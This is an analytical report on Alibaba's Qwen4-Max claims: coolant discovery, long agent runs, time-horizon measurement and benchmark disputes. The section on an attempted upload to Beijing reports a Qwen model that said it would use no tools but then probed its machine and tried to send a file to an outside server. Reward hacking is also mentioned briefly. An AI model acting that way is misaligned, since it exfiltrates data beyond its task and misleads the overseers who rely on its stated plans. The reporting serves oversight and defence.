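Readers can't tell what "validated" means without knowing which properties were tested. The laboratory might have confirmed only that it made the intended molecule, or it might have measured the liquid's viscosity and found it close to the prediction. Engineers might even have run a server in the liquid for a day. The number of samples also matters, because success after three attempts would suggest that the predictions were good, but after 300 it could be due more to the speed of the robots.

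The word "new" is ambiguous too. ITBear's phrase, 新型冷却液材料, could describe a compound nobody had made before or a known compound nobody had used as a coolant. A chemist who knew the compound's structure could settle this by searching for it in the CAS Registry, which lists more than 200 million substances.

Alibaba may have a good reason to keep the molecule secret, since a company that publishes a molecule before applying for a patent can lose the right to patent it. But Alibaba could still publish the coolant's viscosity, heat capacity, flash point and electrical conductivity next to those of a coolant already on the market. An engineer could then judge whether the liquid was any good without knowing what was in it.

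To claim the coolant as a discovery, Alibaba would have to show that the laboratory made the intended molecule, that either the molecule or its use as a coolant is new, and that independent measurements confirm its properties. Making the molecule is a stronger result than predicting it, but it may still be a known compound or a poor coolant.

Alibaba's other scientific demonstration shows the value of making a real sample. Qwen4-Max optimized 24 candidate molecules for a drug target in Alzheimer's disease, using 454 tool calls and 3,239 computational evaluations. ITBear reports that the best candidate had a "nominal" binding affinity about 3.6 times that of the starting molecule, but doesn't mention that any of the candidates were made. At room temperature, a 3.6-fold improvement corresponds to about 0.76 kilocalories per mole of binding energy. Good calculations of binding energy are typically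 off by around 1 kilocalorie per mole, so the improvement could disappear in a lab test.

### Microsoft's coolant from 2025

Microsoft used AI to look for a data-center coolant before Alibaba did. In May 2025, it presented its research platform, Microsoft Discovery, using a PFAS-free immersion coolant as an example. Microsoft's researchers had screened 367,000 candidates in about 200 hours, and a partner then synthesized the chosen one. At its developer conference, the company showed an ordinary PC running a racing game while submerged in the liquid.

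Microsoft's 200 hours covered only the work on computers, while Alibaba's 48 hours apparently included making and testing the samples. If so, Alibaba automated the step that Microsoft had handed to a partner. This difference matters more than the speed of the searches. Alibaba went through molecules about 30 times faster, at 16 a second against one every two seconds, but that comparison is nearly worthless because anyone can easily add a million unsuitable molecules to a list and discard them with the first filter.

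Microsoft provided better evidence that its coolant worked, though. Filling a container large enough for a PC takes liters of liquid, and a computer that keeps running in it shows that the liquid insulates and removes heat, at least for the length of a demonstration. The accounts of Alibaba's launch describe no comparable demonstration.

### The dispute over the A-Lab

The best-known dispute about what an autonomous laboratory has discovered began in November 2023, when researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that their A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from X-ray patterns. The paper's title described the materials as novel.

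Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that the predictions had neglected disorder. The predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in a real crystal two elements may share the same positions at random, and the result is often a material that chemists already know. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

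Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab's work, accepted that a person could analyze the X-ray data better than the software did. But he stood by the laboratory's achievement, saying the purpose had been to show what an autonomous system could do. A laboratory that chooses recipes and makes dozens of compounds in 17 days is useful even if all of them are already known, but claiming they are new requires a check that the A-Lab's software couldn't make.

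Most coolants consist of small organic molecules, which are easier to identify than crystalline powders. Nuclear magnetic resonance shows how a molecule's atoms are connected, so it would leave much less room for this kind of mistake. The more relevant lesson for Alibaba is that outsiders need data to check a claim. Palgrave and Schoop could challenge the A-Lab because its team had published the X-ray data, but no comparable data is available for the coolant.

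Researchers have predicted far more materials than they have made. Google DeepMind's system GNoME predicted 380,000 stable materials, of which laboratories had made 736, or less than 0.2%, according to 科技日报's *零人工介入！上海发布国内首个“超级科研工厂”* (2026). Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so the low share doesn't mean those predictions were wrong. But it shows that a large number of candidates is of little use without a laboratory that can keep up.

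### Agents in laboratories in 2026

Language models have become good at the computational part of the search. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* asks models to find solids that conduct heat well but not electricity, which would help cool stacked chips. All seven models tested found new materials by calculation, averaging 1.3 to 4.0 per run, but only one material, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible route to synthesis. The test didn't include Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba's account is right, Qwen4-Max got past the synthesis problem that stopped nearly all of these candidates, although a liquid is often easier to make than a new crystal.

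A project that OpenAI and Molecule.one announced in June is a good example of how to document laboratory work. GPT-5.4 and Molecule.one's AI, Maria, chose a research area, proposed experiments and ran them in an automated laboratory. They worked on the Chan-Lam coupling, a copper-based reaction that chemists use to make drugs but have struggled to run reliably. The AI's main suggestion was to add TEMPO, a mild oxidant, which raised the yield significantly.

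The robots worked with microliters, and a reaction can behave differently in small volumes. R&D World reports that human chemists therefore repeated representative reactions by hand on a larger scale, including some without the oxidant for comparison. The companies also released a paper. OpenAI called the system "near-autonomous", a more modest claim than Alibaba's, though the evidence for it is much stronger.

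Molecule.one later worked with Google DeepMind, using Gemini 4. In 31 days, the AI conceived and validated a single-vessel process that turns common amines and aldehydes into frameworks for drug molecules. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, a report on chemeurope.com, notes that most of the exact products don't appear in two large catalogs, Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. Their absence doesn't prove that nobody has made them, but other chemists can check it.

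The closest Chinese counterpart to Alibaba's run is Golab, an unattended laboratory in Shanghai that its developers livestreamed for five days in July. It completed 135 computational tasks, and its first round of physical experiments tested four reactions. Three were about 15% more active than the published versions. After the model had learned from these results, a second round raised the activity of one reaction to about eight times its first-round level. Fudan University puts the final result at six times the published value. The two figures are consistent only if the improved reaction was the fourth one, which would have started about 25% below the published value.

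| Project | Time | Work on computers | Work in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's coolant | 48 hours | 2.7 million candidates | four rounds, number of samples unknown |
| Microsoft's coolant | about 200 hours, then synthesis | 367,000 candidates | one chosen coolant, made by a partner |
| A-Lab | 17 days | choice of recipes for 58 targets | 41 compounds reported |
| Golab | 5 days | 135 tasks | two rounds, with four reactions in the first |
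| GPT-5.4 and Maria | three months | proposals and their ranking | 10,080 reactions |

Golab took five days to complete two rounds while working on many unrelated problems at once. Four rounds in two days would be fast, but believable if Alibaba's laboratory had a single goal and had prepared for it.

Other teams are automating different parts of the work. The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's *Knowledge-Driven Autonomous Materials Research via Collaborative Multi-Agent and Robotic System* (2026) describes a robotic system that divides materials research among 19 language-model agents. Researchers at the University of Toronto want AI to help set up the laboratory as well. DeepTech's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) reports that their system built a virtual copy of a laboratory and completed real chemistry experiments. If this works widely, it would reduce the human preparation that makes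 a claim like Alibaba's hard to assess.

Alibaba had also worked on materials before. In July, its research arm, Damo Academy, presented an agent called Elements Claw and four new superconductors, according to *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?* (Chang, 2026).

### From a sample to a tank of coolant

Most of the work on a coolant would remain even after an excellent laboratory result. If the robots made one gram of a liquid slightly lighter than water, filling a 1,000-liter immersion tank would take about 800 kilograms, or 800,000 times as much. A reaction that warms a small vial by a few degrees can overheat dangerously in a large reactor, and a purification method that suits a gram may be far too expensive for a tonne.

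The price per kilogram alone could decide whether a coolant is practical. At $20, filling the tank would cost $16,000, and at $500, $400,000. A search that ranks molecules only by how well they cool will readily pick one that needs six reactions and a rare starting material. An agent can include estimated cost among the properties it searches for, but it isn't clear whether Qwen4-Max did.

Durability testing is harder to speed up. A coolant has to last for years in contact with copper, aluminum, solder, plastic and rubber, any of which it might slowly dissolve or swell. 龙蟠 spent more than 5,000 hours on bench tests of its car coolant, about 30 weeks if it ran them one after another. During a 1,000-hour test, the upper limit for the liquid's conductivity rose from 100 to 150 microsiemens per centimeter. That test was about 20 times as long as Alibaba's run. Laboratories can speed up aging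 by raising the temperature, but they have to show that the heat didn't cause damage that would never happen in normal use.

The coolant also has to be safe, because technicians will breathe the vapor and spill the liquid on their hands, and some of it will eventually reach the environment. In the United States, a company has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new chemical. The European Union requires registration from one tonne a year, little more than the contents of that single tank. A compound already in commercial use would usually have safety data and an established supplier, so a data center might get a better coolant sooner if Qwen4-Max had found a new use for an existing molecule.

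## Leaving the agent to run for days

Alibaba had reported long unattended runs before the 48-hour search for a coolant. In May 2026, it said that Qwen3.7-Max had worked on one program for 35 hours, and in August that Qwen3.8-Max had worked on a software project for 16 days. These runs are the main support for "always-on" in the slogan, although both used models older than Qwen4-Max.

### A faster kernel in 35 hours

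A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip, such as the attention step in a language model. Fast kernels are hard to write because they depend on details of the chip, including how much data it can store near its processing units. Alibaba (2026) reported that Qwen3.7-Max wrote one for the Zhenwu M890, a chip absent from its training data, with no human help after the initial brief.

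According to VentureBeat, the model made 1,158 tool calls and tested candidate kernels 432 times, about once every five minutes. It wrote a version, compiled it, timed it and used the result to revise the code. The final kernel ran ten times as fast as the baseline on average. This average is a geometric mean, which is the usual choice for ratios.

Alibaba describes the baseline as the chip manufacturer's official version of the kernel, while the article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* calls it a standard reference implementation. Programmers often write reference code to be correct and readable rather than fast, so a tenfold speedup over it is much easier to achieve than one over code that specialists have tuned. Both descriptions could fit the same program, since the chip was new and its manufacturer may not have tuned the software yet. The manufacturer, T-Head, is Alibaba's own subsidiary,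 so Alibaba could clear this up by publishing both kernels.

On the same task, the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 reached speedups of 7.3x and 5.0x. VentureBeat reports that they often ended their sessions when they stopped making progress. Qwen3.7-Max kept going and produced a kernel 37% faster than GLM-5.1's, which is a useful gain. But persistence suits this task unusually well, because another failed attempt uses only some tokens and a few minutes on a chip. In a legal review, an agent that stops and reports that it is stuck may be more useful than one that carries on.

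### Sixteen days on one project

The 16-day project was oh-my-cli, a command-line program for running agents, which Qwen3.8-Max built from scratch. A description of the model working on software for "more than ten days" can only fit this run, because the other two coding runs that the Qwen team presented in August were much shorter. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* gives figures for all three:

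| Task | Time | Recorded activity | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building oh-my-cli | 16 days | 265 commits, 127 pull requests, 151 issues | an agent framework, published on GitHub |
| Reproducing a research paper | about 5 days | 7,600 lines of code, 33 training jobs | all six main results, then a gain of 2.7 points |
| Entering a data-science contest | 24 hours | 45 submissions | ahead of 458 of 526 human teams |

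A commit is a saved change to the code, a pull request proposes a set of changes, and an issue records a fault or a request. These counts show that the agent was busy, but 265 commits could contain a well-made program or a long series of repairs to its own mistakes. The contest measures quality more clearly. Alibaba wrote that the model "outperformed human participants", and it did beat most of them, but 68 teams tied with it or beat it.

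Alibaba partly answers the objection that a run's length means little without a count of human interventions and a review of the output. The Qwen team reported zero interventions and published the code of oh-my-cli, so any programmer can review it. But the zero is hard to interpret without a definition of "intervention". In the oh-my-cli run, users sent in requests, and the model turned them into issues, assigned them to itself and wrote the code, so people influenced what it built even if nobody touched the code. This makes the run a weaker example of independence, though a better one of teamwork. It would also help to know whether anyone restarted a crashed server or discarded an earlier run that went badly.

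If a developer spent 20 minutes reviewing each of the 127 pull requests, the review would take about 42 hours, a full working week. That may still be worthwhile for 16 days of programming, but a company that counts only the agent's unattended hours will underestimate the labor it needs.

### Elapsed time, working time and human time

Elapsed time is the total time from the start of a run to its end, while working time excludes periods when the model is waiting for something else to finish. In the research-paper run, the model launched 33 training jobs on graphics chips. If these averaged three hours and ran one after another, they took up 99 of the roughly 125 hours, and the model was idle for most of the five days. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of work in the 16-day run, since an agent that answers user requests has nothing to do when none arrive.

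The Qwen team also had Qwen3.8-Max run online shops for a simulated financial year. The model bought stock, negotiated with suppliers and had to spot 152 fraudulent ones. It turned 100,000 yuan into 416,252, more than 2.5 times what Qwen3.7-Max ended up with. The result suggests that the model can pursue a goal consistently through hundreds of decisions, but it doesn't mean that the model ran for a year of real time.

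Neither elapsed nor working time shows how difficult the job was, since a slow agent could spend a day on something a person does in an hour. The nonprofit METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, therefore measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR says this is not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might need eight hours for a task that takes a person 40.

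To estimate a horizon, METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, then runs each model six times on every task. It fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and b = 1, chosen for simplicity, a model would complete 83% of one-day tasks, 50% of one-week tasks and 20% of four-week tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to ten hours. The 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, is therefore more useful to a manager who wants dependable work.

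METR doesn't count many small, separate jobs as one long task, so a thousand one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks. If each of the 151 issues in the oh-my-cli run would have taken a person two hours, the agent did about 300 hours of human work, but much of that may have been separate two-hour tasks. How long a task the whole run amounts to depends on how much later changes relied on design decisions from the first days. The kernel work is closer to a single long task, because each version built on the results of earlier tests.

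### What current models can finish

METR published its latest results four days after the release of Qwen4-Max. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled in the six months between Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen4-Max. Alibaba's 35-hour run is therefore old evidence by the standards of this field, and Qwen4-Max may well manage harder work.

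The trend in time horizons is more certain than the estimate for any single model. METR warned in May that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks, and it has since added longer ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) pointed out that before that change, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

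*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

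For a prospective user of an AI teammate, the kind of task may matter more than its length. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and mostly answers that a program can check, as the kernel did. The new set includes more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own everyday work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

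A project that lasts for days usually includes both work the agent can test and decisions it can't. An agent building a booking system can test whether the form saves a reservation, but not whether the hotel should accept single-night guests. The longer the agent runs without anyone checking on it, the more of these decisions it makes by itself.

### How small error rates add up

Long runs also give mistakes more chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right with a probability of 99.9%, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a fault is:

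0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

For the 1,158 tool calls of the kernel run, it would be 31%. Most long runs succeed anyway because an agent can notice a fault and repair it. If e is the fault rate, c the share of faults that the agent repairs and n the number of steps, the chance of finishing with no fault left is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. With a fault rate of one in a thousand, this gives:

| Faults repaired | No fault left after 1,000 steps | No fault left after 10,000 steps |
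|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Making the agent ten times better at catching its mistakes has the same effect as having it make a tenth as many. This is why the kernel job was so well suited to a 35-hour run. Broken code usually fails to compile, a slow version shows up in the timing, and the model can return to the best version so far. The legal review offers almost no such help, because a missed clause produces no error message.

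A kernel could be fast because it gives slightly wrong answers for unusual inputs that nobody tested. A model can also learn to exploit such gaps in the tests, earning a high score without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. VentureBeat reports that Qwen3.7-Max had a system that detected the model's own attempts to cheat in training and added rules against them. Self-checking is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't replace tests the agent has never seen.

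Real mistakes aren't independent. An agent that misreads the brief at the third step may carry out the next 997 correctly and still deliver the wrong thing. Its own checks may repeat the misreading. A person who sees an early draft, as Alibaba intends with Live Delivery, has a good chance of catching this kind of error.

### Scheduling Alibaba's own servers

Alibaba Cloud also tried Qwen4-Max on a job that never ends, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "always-on" than a project with a deadline. The job was to decide when and on which servers to run requests to AI models that label data, for example by sorting pictures into categories. Newzroom dot Africa reports that Qwen4-Max lowered the scheduling cost by 10.42% on average against a reference baseline. In offline tests, it also reached the best schedule more than 14.61 times faster.

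Both improvements would be valuable on a large scale. A $1 million bill would fall by about $104,000, and the time to find a schedule would drop from an hour to about four minutes. The saving is also easier to check than most of the launch results, because anyone with the list of requests and prices can calculate a schedule's cost.

How much credit the model deserves depends on the baseline. A 10% improvement would be impressive over a scheduler that engineers had tuned for years, but could be routine over a simple rule such as serving requests in order of arrival. It also matters whether Qwen4-Max made each scheduling decision itself or wrote a conventional program to make them. A program would be cheaper and more predictable, and engineers could inspect it before using it.

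An offline test uses recorded or simulated requests, so a bad schedule doesn't delay anyone. On live servers, the scheduler has to handle machine failures and sudden jumps in demand at any hour. Newzroom dot Africa mentions offline tests only in connection with the speed, so it is unclear whether the 10.42% saving came from live operation. Neither figure measures how long Qwen4-Max ran the system without an engineer stepping in.

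### An attempted upload to Beijing

An agent can also do something unrelated to its task. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published by the Canadian company Cohere on 26 October 2026, describes an incident with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the small model that previewed the Qwen4 design. Cohere was running a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst, and the task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads.

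In a test by Cohere, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then inspected the machine it was running on and tried to send a file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The file held only short placeholder text, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere's test environment had no internet connection, so nothing got out. When Cohere reran the prompt from a clean start, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

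Such attempts were rare in Cohere's tests, occurring in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a single job of 1,158 tool calls would have at most about a 1.2% chance of including one. But AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), a Reuters story, reports Cohere's estimate that a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 attempts in that time. A large provider would therefore probably see the behavior every week, even though one customer might never encounter it. Cohere's rate comes from tests of a different and much smaller model, so it is not an estimate for Qwen4-Max.

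Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behavior was deliberate or a leftover from training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that outside researchers quickly favored the second explanation. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for completing tasks. If many of Alibaba's simulations saved files to its own cloud, a model could learn to do the same. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that Cohere's own models had also picked up strange habits in training and that intent was very hard to determine.

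Critics argued that Cohere had steered the model towards the behavior. While investigating what triggered the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command, so that test can't show how often the model would act this way on its own. Cohere also has a commercial interest, since it sells models to governments and companies that might otherwise use Qwen. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst's warning that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". The evidence is consistent with his warning, but behavior left over from training would explain it without any plan to collect customers' data.

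Alibaba gave no public answer in the first days. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: Upload-Versuch nach Peking* (2026) reported on 27 October that the company hadn't replied to VentureBeat or The Register. By then, people had downloaded the model more than three million times. They would all have benefited from knowing where the server's address came from, and Alibaba was best placed to find out.

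The closed network stopped the upload, and it worked whatever the cause. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone, because nobody has to watch it. Checking each of 1,158 tool calls for 30 seconds would take a person almost ten hours. A harness can instead block all network addresses except the few that the job needs and ask a person to approve any exception.

### Safety training and secure code

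The safety training Stan described for Qwen4-Max targets deliberate misuse, so it would do little about an incident like this one. A habit of saving files to the wrong server involves no attack or malicious user, so finding it requires inspecting the simulated workplaces or testing for network requests that nobody asked for.

Alibaba has safeguards outside the model. In May, it said its model platform, Bailian, came with guardrails to keep agents within set boundaries. How much these help during a long run depends on what the boundaries cover, such as which folders an agent may change and how much money it may spend.

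Code written during an unattended run can also create risks that outlast the run. For example, a function may pass every ordinary test but let a stranger read a customer's bookings. Newzroom dot Africa reports that the score on the Last Secure Code Bench, which counts a function only if it both works and is secure, rose from 22.0% to 31.8%, presumably in comparison with Qwen3.8-Max. About 68% of the functions still didn't work, weren't secure, or both.

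Benchmarks of this kind tend to use functions that are easy to get wrong, so everyday code should do better. Code from a 16-day run still needs a security review before it goes into service. The agent can help with the review, since finding and fixing flaws is the part of security work that Alibaba kept in the training data.

### Where the files go

An agent that works for days reads many files, and the harness sends their contents to the model as part of the record. With Qwen4-Max, this record goes to a server run by Alibaba or another host, even when the agent runs on the customer's computer. Whether a legal or engineering department can use the model may depend on where that server is.

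In May, customers could reach Qwen3.7-Max only through servers in China, which VentureBeat expected to put off many American and European companies. Alibaba Cloud now lists 31 regions and advises customers to choose the data center nearest their users. Features, prices, and the terms on where Alibaba processes and stores data, and for how long, differ by region. Alibaba lists no public region in Africa, so African customers would normally have to send their files to another continent, which may conflict with local law.

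Qwen Cloud advertises an isolated private network and dedicated infrastructure for every deployment. This should keep customers' traffic separate, but it doesn't determine how long Alibaba keeps the record, which of its employees can read it or whether the company may train on it. A customer would need those terms in the contract before giving an agent access to a shared drive for a weekend.

Companies that can't send their files outside the company can still run Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights are public, if they can afford servers for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. They would be wise to cut off its internet access too, as Cohere did with the smaller model.

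## What outside testers found

Alibaba's most widely reported claim for Qwen4-Max was about coding. Deccan Chronicle wrote that the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These were Alibaba's own scores. Outside testers have since found that Qwen4-Max is much better than its predecessor and costs far less to run, but is still well behind the leading American models.

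### Alibaba's own table

The coding claim holds on only some tests. By 박's count, Qwen4-Max led on only four of Alibaba's 16 published benchmarks. Stan, citing the business site FourWeekMBA, reports that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 75.7 to 74.2 on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of software engineering, but scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

In Terminal-Bench, an agent works on a computer by typing commands, and it completes a task only if the result passes a set of automatic tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the company's setup, which uses 66 tasks and three attempts at each. If Alibaba did the same, the three scores correspond to 96, 118 and 133 successes in 198 attempts, which would put Qwen4-Max about seven tasks behind Opus 5.5 and 12 behind Kimi. Luck could explain part of the smaller gap but probably not the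 larger one. The 1.5-point lead on DeepSWE could easily be luck, unless the test has thousands of tasks.

Alibaba seems to have treated its rival Kimi K3.1 Pro fairly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured that model at 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost exactly the score in Alibaba's table. But Alibaba also claims that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had already replaced with Fable 5.2.

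### A higher score at a third of the cost

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter of the score. The company introduced version 5 on 27 October, three weeks before Alibaba released Qwen4-Max. These are the scores of some of the main models:

| Model | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | not given |
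| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $3.68 |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | $3.27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34 | $10.02 |

一水 reported most of the November figures, and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from a chart in TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The costs for Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models date from October, when Opus 5.5 scored 58. GPT-6.2 Astra entered the list in second place later in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

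Nine points is a large gain for a model of the same total size, and the cost per task fell by 67%. 一水 attributes the lower cost to shorter output as well as lower prices, since Qwen4-Max wrote about 105,000 tokens per task and Qwen3.8-Max about 171,000. But at list prices, that output cost only about $0.47 per task for Qwen4-Max and $1.03 for Qwen3.8-Max, so cheaper and shorter output explains about 8% of the saving.

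Nearly all the rest must come from the input the model rereads. The cost of everything except output fell by 69%, and the price of cached input fell by 70%. If almost all the input was cached, the price cut would explain the saving even if Qwen4-Max read as much as its predecessor.

The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* shows how quickly rereading increases the number of tokens a model reads. On a test of office work in August, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, 4.6 times as many as Qwen3.7-Max's 14, but read 15 times as many tokens.

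Qwen4-Max compared worst with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 12 points higher at about 39% of the cost per task. OpenAI charges more per token for Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so Sol must have used far fewer tokens or cached them more cheaply. A company that compared only token prices could choose Qwen4-Max and pay more for worse work.

Scores and costs also depend on how much a model reasons. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest reasoning setting and 58 at its highest, while its cost rose from $0.98 to $10.04. According to GYIBB's *Qwen4 Max Review (2026)* (2026), an automated digest of user comments, Artificial Analysis had plotted Qwen4-Max at only one setting. Buyers couldn't yet tell whether a cheaper setting would score almost as well.

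Another evaluator, Vals AI, ranked Qwen4-Max 11th on its index, with 63.20% accuracy. TecStudio reports that this was the highest rank for a Chinese model. So Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index and lost to it by three points on the other, and neither result shows which is better for a particular job. On the Vals index, Qwen4-Max cost $9.33 and took about 65 minutes, so $3.27 isn't a general price for a piece of work.

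### How close the tests come to real projects

Several of the nine tests are directly relevant to Alibaba's promise of finished work, most of all AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the tasks in AA-Briefcase as parts of projects that would take people several weeks, with thousands of source files. It grades agents on whether they met the requirements and on the quality of their analysis and presentation. The current version has 91 tasks in four scenarios and makes up 15% of the index. In October, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is smaller and cheaper than Opus 5.5, had the highest score on the test.

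FrontierCode 2.0 counts for another 15%. Agents make 132 changes to real open-source projects, and the test estimates whether each project's maintainers would accept them. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. The best model in October reached 46%, far below the scores in the 70s on DeepSWE. The tasks are different, but the low scores are a reminder that working code can still need repair before maintainers would accept it.

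The index covers less of Alibaba's second promise, that the model can work for long periods without help. Qwen3.8-Max took an average of 43.3 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, while the median for comparable models was 11.7 minutes. Alibaba's search for a coolant lasted about 66 times as long as the 43.3-minute average.

None of the nine tests measures how well an agent handles comments on an early draft, so they don't assess Live Delivery. The tests also use mainly English text. Artificial Analysis tests images and other languages separately, so the vision Qwen4-Max uses to inspect its games doesn't count towards the 43 points. An office that works mostly with Chinese documents may get better or worse results than the index suggests.

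### The argument over the index

Some of the early discussion of Qwen4-Max was about whether to trust these scores. Commenters quoted by GYIBB found it suspicious that Artificial Analysis had changed its index within days of Chinese models getting close to the top, and one called the index "all but useless".

The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from three points on version 4.3 of the index to 12 on version 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, although Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights. Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 in August, according to The Decoder. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reported a score of 58 and a cost of $1.13 per task. A September update scored 34 on version 5, at a cost of about $10. The lower score doesn't mean the update made the model worse, because scores from different versions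 of the index aren't comparable.

In September, Artificial Analysis gave two reasons for version 5. The best models were scoring so high on an older science test that it no longer distinguished between them, and the company wanted more private questions so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. It said it had been planning version 5 for months and had held back changes during major launches. In version 5, 60% of the score comes from tests or answers that the company keeps private.

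Private questions make cheating harder, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check the test. If the private tests had caused most of the fall in the Chinese models' scores, critics would have a stronger case. But the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 exam questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 research tasks, and Artificial Analysis lists both as public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and 34% on them, against 68% and 59% for Opus 5.5. With their weights of 10% and 15%, these two tests account for about seven of the 12 points between the models:

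0.10 × (68 − 37) + 0.15 × (59 − 34) ≈ 6.9

Other researchers can rerun both tests. They could also object to the weights, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for only 10%, but swapping the weights of the two terminal tests would shrink the gap by only about 1.6 points. The timing is also weak evidence of bias, because Chinese companies release new models so often that almost any change to the index would come soon after a release.

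Another commenter defended Qwen4-Max without relying on the index, placing it between Claude Sonnet and Opus 5.5 on agent tests such as DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench and calling it "VERY close to the frontier". That is generous, as Alibaba's own table shows it 11 points behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench. But the commenter has a point about the index's relevance, because exam questions and theoretical physics make up 20% of it, and a firm that wants help with spreadsheets may reasonably care less about them.

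Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how evaluators can build meaningful tests at the frontier. Evaluators also have to keep replacing their tests. By the start of December, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5.0.2 and replaced Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 4.1. Qwen3.8-Max still scored 34.

### Choosing between two anonymous answers

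Arena, a website that ranks AI models, relies on people's preferences. A visitor makes a request, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. If two models have ratings A and B, the expected share of votes for the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

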